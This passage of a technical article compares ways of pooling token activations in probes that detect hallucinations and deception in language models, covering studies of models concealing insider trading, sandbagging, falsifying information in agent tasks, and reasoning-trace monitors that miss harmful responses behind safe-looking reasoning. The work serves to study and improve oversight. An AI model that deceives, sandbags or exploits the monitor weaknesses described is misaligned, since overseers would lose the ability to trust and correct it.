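Fujikawa and Sato make that comparison. Their network computes 256 features from the activation $h_i$ of each token, using the same layer $W$ for every token. It then takes the maximum of each feature $j$ over the whole answer and weighs the maxima to get the score $z$:

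$$u_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h_i),\qquad v_j=\max_i u_{i,j},\qquad z=w^\top v.$$

The maxima can come from different tokens, such as a doubtful name and a doubtful year, as with the heads of MultiMax. RAGLens pools SAE features in the same way, but training shapes these features for the task.

The order of the steps matters for the maximum. When Fujikawa and Sato took the maximum of the raw activation dimensions first and applied the network afterwards, the maximum did worse than the mean in 9 of 12 combinations of model and question set. When they computed the features first, the maximum did better than the mean in all 12. Changing the order shifted the mean's results by at most 0.2 points.

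Using more features improves detection, and only part of the gain comes from letting the detector combine tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia, increasing the number of features from one to 256 raised AUROC from 0.833 to 0.924 with the maximum and from 0.770 to 0.896 with the mean.

Fujikawa and Sato also argue that a false answer teaches the network more under the maximum. The argument concerns the gradient $\nabla z$, which lists how much the score would change with a small change in each trained weight. A small training step on one answer improves that answer's score in proportion to the squared length of its gradient, if the starting score is the same. For a false answer of $T$ tokens, with at most $s$ signal tokens for any one feature, they prove that

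$$\frac{\lVert\nabla z_{\max}\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla z_{\mathrm{mean}}\rVert^2}\;\ge\;C\left(\frac{T}{s}\right)^2.$$

The constant $C$ depends on the range of the feature values and activation lengths at the signal tokens.

If an answer has 100 tokens and two of them are signal tokens with identical activations, the gradient under the maximum is that of one signal token. Under the mean, only 2 of the 100 terms are nonzero, so the gradient is 1/50 as long, and the ratio of the squared gradient lengths is 2,500. The guarantee is weaker if the signal tokens differ. With feature values and activation lengths between 1 and 3, $C$ is 1/9 and the ratio is at least about 278.

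The proof requires each feature to be exactly zero at every token except its signal tokens. ReLU makes exact zeros possible, but training doesn't enforce them. If the other 98 tokens have 5% of the signal tokens' value, the mean is 6.9% of that value instead of 2%, and the ratio for the output weights $w$ drops from 2,500 to 210. The first layer is even more sensitive, because its gradient includes every token at which the feature is above zero, however slightly. If the feature is above zero at all 100 tokens and the tokens have similar activations, averaging barely shrinks this part of the gradient.

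The theorem covers only false answers, so it doesn't account for the false spikes that the maximum picks up in true answers. Fujikawa and Sato point out that a larger gradient on one answer doesn't guarantee faster learning across all answers. They trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so a gradient that is uniformly 50 times smaller does little harm by itself.

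### From short answers to a thousand tokens

Answers to the four question sets average 6 to 35 tokens. In a six-token answer, a wrong name of two tokens is a third of the text, so taking the mean dilutes its signal little. LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for detailed factual answers, is a stronger test. Fujikawa and Sato ran it with limits of 256 and 1,024 tokens. The table shows the AUROC for whole answers, with the four short-answer sets averaged together.

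| Model and answers | Last token | HaMI without agreement | HaMI | Mean of each feature | Maximum of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, short | 0.824 | 0.825 | 0.877 | 0.847 | 0.866 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, up to 256 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.675 | 0.768 | 0.781 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, up to 1,024 | 0.748 | 0.818 | 0.815 | 0.851 | 0.861 |
| Mistral-Nemo, short | 0.849 | 0.870 | 0.889 | 0.882 | 0.897 |
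| Mistral-Nemo, up to 256 | 0.619 | 0.672 | 0.673 | 0.669 | 0.750 |
| Mistral-Nemo, up to 1,024 | 0.669 | 0.716 | 0.714 | 0.728 | 0.849 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, short | 0.889 | 0.876 | 0.885 | 0.879 | 0.900 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, up to 256 | 0.655 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, up to 1,024 | 0.720 | 0.783 | 0.784 | 0.742 | 0.788 |

On short answers, the maximum beats the mean by about 2 points. The two networks have the same design and search budget, so the pooling rule is the main difference between them. HaMI without agreement does worse than the mean of features in 11 of the 12 short-answer tests, so picking out the top tokens isn't enough to beat averaging. But HaMI uses a different loss, so its lower scores may not be due to pooling.

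The largest gain that Niu and colleagues found for HaMI over the last token did not recur in Fujikawa and Sato's tests either. With Llama-3.3-70B, Niu and colleagues measured 0.770 for the last-token classifier SAPLMA and 0.814 for HaMI without agreement. Fujikawa and Sato measured 0.890 and 0.876 for the same two methods. Their study had about twice as many training answers on three of the four question sets and compressed the model differently, so SAPLMA may have been better trained.

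On long answers, the maximum's lead over the mean varies greatly between models. For Mistral-Nemo it grew with length, as the statistical model predicts. It grew less clearly for Llama-3.3-70B, from 2.8 to 4.6 points. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 1.3 points at the lower length limit and 1.0 at the higher one. That model's answers averaged only 391 tokens at the higher limit, and the judge labeled about nine in ten of them false, so they probably contained many wrong tokens rather than a few.

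The result for the 70B model is based on very few false answers, 35 in training and 75 in testing. With so few, the choice of test answers alone gives the AUROC a standard error of roughly 3 points, so a lead of 4.6 points could be chance. Mistral-Nemo's lead of 12.1 points is too large to explain this way, but its two detectors use different layers (layer 8 for the maximum and layer 18 for the mean), which may account for part of the gap.

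The labels may also miss isolated errors in long answers. GPT-5 mini assigned the labels from its own knowledge, without references or web search. Longer answers make more claims, so if one wrong detail were enough to make an answer false, the share of false answers should rise with length. Instead, it fell from 12% to 7% in Mistral-Nemo's training data and from 15% to 4% in Llama-3.3-70B's. The longer prompts also asked for more structure, which could have contributed to the fall by changing what the models claimed. If GPT-5 mini mostly caught answers with several errors, LongFact is a weaker test of sparse evidence than the length of its answers suggests.

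The maximum is much faster to compute than HaMI with agreement. On short answers, it scores 2,500 to 5,300 answers a second once the activations are available, whereas HaMI with agreement scores fewer than one every three seconds because it has to sample and group answers.

### Labels on the wrong words themselves

A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by labelling the errors directly. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each name, date and citation in long answers and mark whether it found support. They trained their probe on these marked spans, which have a median length of five tokens.

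Even a span can be too coarse. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore treat each span as a small bag. If $p_i$ is the probe's probability at token $i$ and $\ell$ is the ordinary loss for yes-or-no predictions, they minimise

$$L=(1-\omega)\sum_i c_i\,\ell(y_i,p_i)+\omega\sum_{S}\ell\big(y_S,\max_{i\in S}p_i\big).$$

In the first sum, every token in a span $S$ has the span's label $y_S$, and every token outside the spans has a label of 0. Tokens inside spans count ten times as much as others ($c_i=10$ instead of 1). The second sum compares only the highest probability in each span with that span's label. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the loss gradually shifts from correcting the probe at every token to correcting it at the highest-probability token in each span. By the end, the loss ignores tokens outside the spans, so training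 may not correct falsely high probabilities there.

The linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.854 on LongFact answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 0.867 on answers from Llama-3.3-70B. A version that also trains small changes to the language model reached 0.894 and 0.905. At an FPR of 10%, it detected 68% and 72% of the wrong entities. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that linear probes miss nonlinear patterns in the activations and reports better token-level detection with a small neural network.

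These figures measure how well a probe ranks single entities, so they aren't comparable with Fujikawa and Sato's figures for whole answers. False alarms also add up across entities, as they do across tokens. If errors are independent, a probe with an FPR of 10% per entity raises at least one false alarm in 96% of answers that contain 30 correct entities.

Obeso and colleagues also took the maximum token score over each whole answer in two tests. On worked solutions to mathematics problems, which have no marked entities, the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.845 with the smaller Llama model and 0.864 with the larger. On short factual questions, they used the probe with small model changes and stopped the model as soon as any token's score crossed a threshold. Without monitoring, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions, and under 30% of its attempts were correct. Monitoring raised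 that share, but reducing false answers meaningfully also removed about half of the correct ones.

Span labels let the probe learn separately from each error in a long answer, and from the correct entities around it, without first working out which words caused a response-level label. Training on long answers seems to matter. Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 AUROC lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, while probes trained on long answers lost under 0.05 on short ones. However, Obeso and colleagues didn't train the same probe on response-level labels, so we don't know how much the span labels themselves help.

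The labelling is expensive and error-prone. A human annotator agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of 50 spans. When Obeso and colleagues planted errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, Claude found 80.6% of them but also marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities as wrong. If one entity in ten is wrong, these rates imply that nearly two-thirds of the "hallucinated" labels fall on correct entities. Labelling a whole answer false whenever it contains a marked error would also be unreliable, because a longer answer is more likely to contain a wrong mark.

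Errors in the relation between real entities are harder to label, because no single name or date is wrong. Claude sometimes marked a whole phrase in these cases, which brings back some of the uncertainty about which tokens matter. Developers can reuse labelled answers across models. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B did about as well when trained on labelled answers from Llama-3.1-8B as when trained on Mistral's own, with differences in AUROC of at most 0.02.

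## Deception and reasoning probes: which tokens are pooled

Hallucination detectors usually pool the whole answer, because that is where the wrong words are. Evidence of deception can be outside the answer, since a model's reasoning may contain a plan to lie even when no single word of the answer looks false. A developer therefore has to choose which tokens to pool as well as how to pool them. The options include the prompt, the reasoning, the final answer, the last few tokens and the whole text.

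Suppose a model writes 900 tokens of reasoning and a 100-token answer, and 20 tokens of the answer score 6 while all other tokens score 0. The mean score is 0.12 over all tokens, 1.2 over the answer and 0 over the reasoning. In the statistical model, suppose five signal tokens are raised by 4 and the FPR is 1%. Pooling only 100 tokens that include all five, instead of all 1,000, raises the mean's TPR from 5% to 37% and the maximum's from 92% to 99%. If the developer pools 100 tokens that contain no signal, both TPRs fall to 1%.

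### Apollo Research's deception probes

In *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, pooled the tokens in the model's response. They trained probes on activations from Llama-3.3-70B, using two training sets. One contrasts instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other consists of responses to simple role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes on more realistic scenarios, in which the model conceals insider trading or sandbags, meaning that it deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities.

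The score for a response is the average of the probe's scores over the response tokens, excluding the prompt. The settings that Apollo released for the sandbagging responses also exclude the reasoning written before the answer. The excluded text still affects the score indirectly through the answer's activations.

The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, depending on the test. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. The 1% rate doesn't apply to honest responses in the trading and sandbagging scenarios, which resemble the deceptive responses much more closely than ordinary chat does. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider the probes promising but not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

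Averaging token scores can work well even when the individual scores are hard to interpret. *Try training token-level probes*, a short research note, describes deception scores that fluctuate between honesty and dishonesty throughout some texts and mark every token as deceptive in others. If the model really represented deception at all those tokens, probes trained on different data should peak in the same places, but Apollo's two training sets produce different patterns. The note therefore suggests that the training data or the training method is responsible. If the peaks are mostly noise, averaging reduces their effect, whereas taking the maximum would select one of them.

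In some deception data, no single token contains the lie. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* shows token scores for the same reply under two personas, each set by the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model). Any difference in the scores must come from the persona. The persona can affect the score of every token in the reply, so averaging dilutes its effect less than it would dilute the effect of one false word.

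A developer can also read tokens that come after the response. One of the probes in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) appends a question asking whether the last response was deceptive, fills in the answer "No", and reads the final token. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues appended a similar question to prompts, before the model had written its response.

### One template, opposite effects

An experiment from September 2026 shows how much the choice of response tokens can matter. Initially, probes trained on Apollo's role-playing data and tested on its sandbagging data had AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273 on five models smaller than Apollo's. Values this far below 0.5 mean the probes usually ranked sandbagging responses below honest ones. An operator could fix this by reversing the score, but would need labelled sandbagging examples to know this was necessary.

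The role-playing responses are free dialogue, while the sandbagging responses answer multiple-choice questions in a fixed format with tags. Averaging over the whole response might make a probe sensitive to that difference. To test this, the experiment replaced each sandbagging response with a stock sentence that stated only the chosen answer, and kept the original label. It compared averaging over the whole response with averaging over the last four tokens, on 912 pairs of original and replacement responses. The table gives the AUROC on Llama-3.2-3B.

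| Tokens averaged | Original response | Fixed template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The two changes differ by 0.400, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.350 to 0.448. The experimenter later found that the code had split some training conversations incorrectly. Correcting this reduced the difference only to 0.395.

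The two rules give much closer results on the template than on the original responses. This makes sense if the chosen answer is a single letter, because the template is then only about ten tokens long and the last four are a large part of it. In the original responses, the whole-response average includes all the reasoning and tags that the four-token average leaves out.

However, the experiment fitted a separate probe for each rule, so both the probe and the tokens it scored changed between rules. Scoring the same responses with each probe under both rules would separate the two effects.

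The experiment also can't show that format caused the reversed ranking, because the template removes the model's reasoning along with the tags. The labels were based partly on that reasoning, so a response labelled as sandbagging may no longer contain anything deceptive. In earlier trials, removing only the tags didn't meaningfully improve the whole-response results. The experiment used one template, which always put the answer near the end, and confirmed the result on one model. In an earlier trial on another model, Gemma-2-9B, the template barely changed the AUROC of the whole-response average.

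The subject of the question could also help separate deceptive responses from honest ones. Most of the deceptive responses answer questions from WMDP, a test of knowledge useful for building weapons, and most of the honest ones answer questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. A score based only on which test a question came from reaches an AUROC of 0.946. The opposite effects of the template also appeared within each test, but this check is weak because there were only 21 deceptive MMLU responses and 29 honest WMDP responses.

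### Labels on the false word

A developer can label the tokens that make a statement false instead of choosing tokens by position. *Try training token-level probes* tested this on a small scale with Qwen2.5-0.5B, using questions that each had a correct and an incorrect answer. For example, one answer says that the capital of France, on the Seine, is Paris, and the other says that it is London. Claude 3.5 Haiku marked the false tokens in about 100 incorrect answers. The experiment excluded examples in which Haiku skipped a token or found nothing false.

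The note compared four ways to train a linear probe. Training on the mean activation worked about as well as training on the last token, while copying the answer's label to every token worked badly. The probe trained on individual token labels gave high scores to the incorrect word in the answer and little else in most of the examples shown, which were lightly selected. It did worse on words that span several tokens.

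The probe trained with mean pooling couldn't locate the error even when only its highest-scoring token was used, which was the same in the true and false answers. If that token comes before the wrong word, its activation is also the same in both answers, so the maximum score doesn't distinguish them.

The token-level probe also classified whole statements better than the mean-trained probe, using 114 labelled statements compared with more than 600. A label for every token may provide more information than one label per statement. But the two probes had different test sets, and the token-level probe's was very small. The experiment also used the test data to choose the strength of the penalty on large weights, and it didn't compare the token-level probe with attention probes or probes trained on the maximum.

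The probe did not immediately generalise to factual statements in a different format. That test was tiny and mostly negative, although the probe seemed to work to some extent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote all the answers, so the probe learned to detect false words rather than Qwen's intention to deceive. Obeso and colleagues tested detailed labelling on a much larger scale, using span labels for invented names and dates in answers of up to several paragraphs.

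It isn't always obvious which token to label as the error. In "The human heart has two chambers", nothing is wrong yet at "two", because the sentence could continue with "atria". The activation at "two" can't depend on the next word, so a probe can detect the error only at "chambers" or later.

### Scores across a reasoning trace

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, so a monitor can try to predict a bad answer before the model writes it. Chrabaszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, pool activations from the prompt and the reasoning but not from the final response. They predict whether the response will be harmful, as judged by a separate classifier called WildGuard, and, in another set of tests, whether the answer to a mathematics problem will be wrong.

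Their main probe takes the maximum of each feature, as Fujikawa and Sato's network does, but updates it at every token. A small neural network $\phi$ computes the features from each activation $h_i$:

$$u_t=\max_{i\le t}\phi(h_i),\qquad s_t=w^\top u_t+b.$$

It does this at many layers and combines the scores $s_t$ into one probability per token. The features in $u_t$ can only rise, but the score can fall because some weights in $w$ are negative. Suppose two features have weights 1 and −1. A token with values (2, 0) gives a score of 2. If a later token has values (0, 3), the running maximum becomes (2, 3) and the score drops to −1. The running maximum begins in the prompt, so a harmful request can raise a feature before the model starts reasoning. If the model then decides to refuse, the score can fall only if features with negative weights rise.

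In May 2026, an earlier version of the paper reported that the maximum reached an AUROC of up to 0.95 for harmful responses, while the mean and the last token were close to chance. The near-chance result for the mean came from a rounding error. Chrabaszcz and colleagues had suggested that the mean dilutes a few important tokens among the many neutral ones in a long chain of thought, which fits the statistical model but was the wrong explanation for this result.

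The mean and last-token probes compare two class scores that are in the thousands but typically differ by about 1. The first version stored them in bfloat16, a number format in which neighbouring values of that size are 8 to 16 apart. Scores of 2,001 and 2,003 would both become 2,000, which erases the difference that decides the prediction. In the revised version, which uses a more precise format, Chrabaszcz and colleagues report these averages for harmful responses:

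| Pooling over prompt and reasoning | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Maximum of each feature | 0.925 |
| Mean | 0.913 |
| Last token | 0.720 |

The remaining gap between the maximum and the mean is too small to show that dilution is a serious problem in these tests. The harmful subject of a request may affect activations throughout the reasoning, in which case the evidence isn't sparse. The comparison also doesn't isolate the pooling rule, because the maximum probe uses a neural network with tens of millions of parameters, while the mean and last-token probes use a simpler classifier that models each class as a normal distribution.

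Pooling produces one final score, but how the score changes along the text can also be informative. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained a second classifier on features of the whole series of probabilities, such as its slope, its variance and its last value relative to its peak. This classifier did better than the final max-pooled score in 89 of 112 combinations of model, training data and test data on harmful responses, and significantly worse in 14. In the 34 combinations where the final score had an AUROC below 0.70, the average gain was 21.7 points.

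The level at which the score settles matters most for detecting harmful responses. For wrong answers in mathematics, the best features measure volatility, such as how often the score crosses its own average. No feature is in the top ten for both tasks. Keeping only the maximum or mean score discards this information about order.

On math problems, the gains rarely carry over to a different dataset. A classifier trained and tested on the same dataset gained 20 points on GSM8K, a set of school problems, and 6 on the harder MATH set. When the classifier was trained on one set and tested on the other, five of the seven models showed no gain. Some of the GSM8K gain may come from correcting a reversed score, since the max-pooled probe's AUROC there was as low as 0.31 for one model.

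For a monitor that reads only the text, the hardest cases are the 508 where the reasoning looks safe but the response is harmful. Despite the high average AUROC, the max-pooled probe caught 38.4% of these and the trajectory classifier 42.1%, at a false positive rate of 5% on safe responses. The difference between the two was not statistically significant.

### Averages that capture meaning

Some research on generated text more clearly supports using the mean. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) studied how to turn a model's activations into one vector that represents the meaning of a text. They asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scene described by each of 1,024 image captions, and collected the activations from the first 128 tokens of each response.

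To evaluate the vectors, they compared them with vectors that an image model produced from the actual pictures. If $u_i$ is the language model's vector for caption $i$, the similarity of captions $i$ and $j$ is

$$K_{ij}=u_i^\top u_j.$$

They computed the same table of similarities for the images and measured how well the two tables agree. Agreement is high if captions of similar pictures have similar vectors. The mean over the generated tokens did better than any single token, max pooling, or attention pooling. It scored 0.410, compared with 0.184 for the mean over the prompt. For prompts, averaging was no better than using one of the best tokens near the end.

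Pooling for search aims to preserve what a text is about overall, whereas a detector has to preserve one property even if nearly everything else in the text is ordinary. Suppose every harmless token in the pesticide essay has the activation (1, 0) and each of the 40 harmful tokens has (0, 1). The essay's mean is (0.96, 0.04), and its cosine similarity to the mean of an entirely harmless essay is 0.999. This suits a search engine, since both essays are about pesticides, but the score barely reflects the instructions for poisoning someone.

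The mean still contains the evidence in this example. A probe that reads only the second number gets 0.04 instead of 0, and it can detect the difference if that number varies little among harmless essays. Wang, Isola and Cheung measure similarity across all directions at once, so their results don't show whether a rare feature would be distinguishable from noise in its own direction.

### What a reproducible result must specify

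Researchers should report which tokens the detector pools from the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, and whether it includes tags, turn markers and end-of-text tokens. They should report this separately for training and testing. "The mean over the response" could include or exclude the reasoning, and the template experiment and Apollo's settings differed on this for the same responses. If the detector uses a window at the end, researchers should also report its length and how they chose it.

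The pooling formula should include every step between the activations and the final score. The template experiment scaled each pooled vector to length 1 before scoring it, so two responses with the same average token score can rank differently. The report should also specify the layer, the number format, and whether each pooling rule had its own probe.

*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deception by models that use software tools, recorded Gemini models at work and fed the recordings to a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, to obtain activations. Its probe for falsified information reached an AUROC of 0.979. A probe on GLM's activations can therefore detect falsification in text written by Gemini, but this result doesn't show what a probe on Gemini's own activations would detect.

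A false-positive rate also needs a unit. *AgentDecept* sets its thresholds on single turns but counts detections over whole recordings, which can contain many turns. At an FPR of 2% per neutral turn, the probe caught 56.8% of the recordings with falsification, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. False alarms add up over turns as they do over tokens, so an FPR of 1% per turn becomes 18% over 20 turns if the errors are independent. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measure their 1% FPR over whole responses, so it isn't comparable to *AgentDecept*'s 1% per turn.

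A report should also include the prompts. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance, far more than the layer, the training data or the pooling rule. That share depends on which options the comparison included. If pooling rules perform similarly on short responses, they would explain little of the variation in a comparison that used only those, even if they differed greatly on responses of 10,000 tokens. A report should therefore also give the lengths of the texts, and preferably publish the individual token scores so that others can apply a different rule to them.
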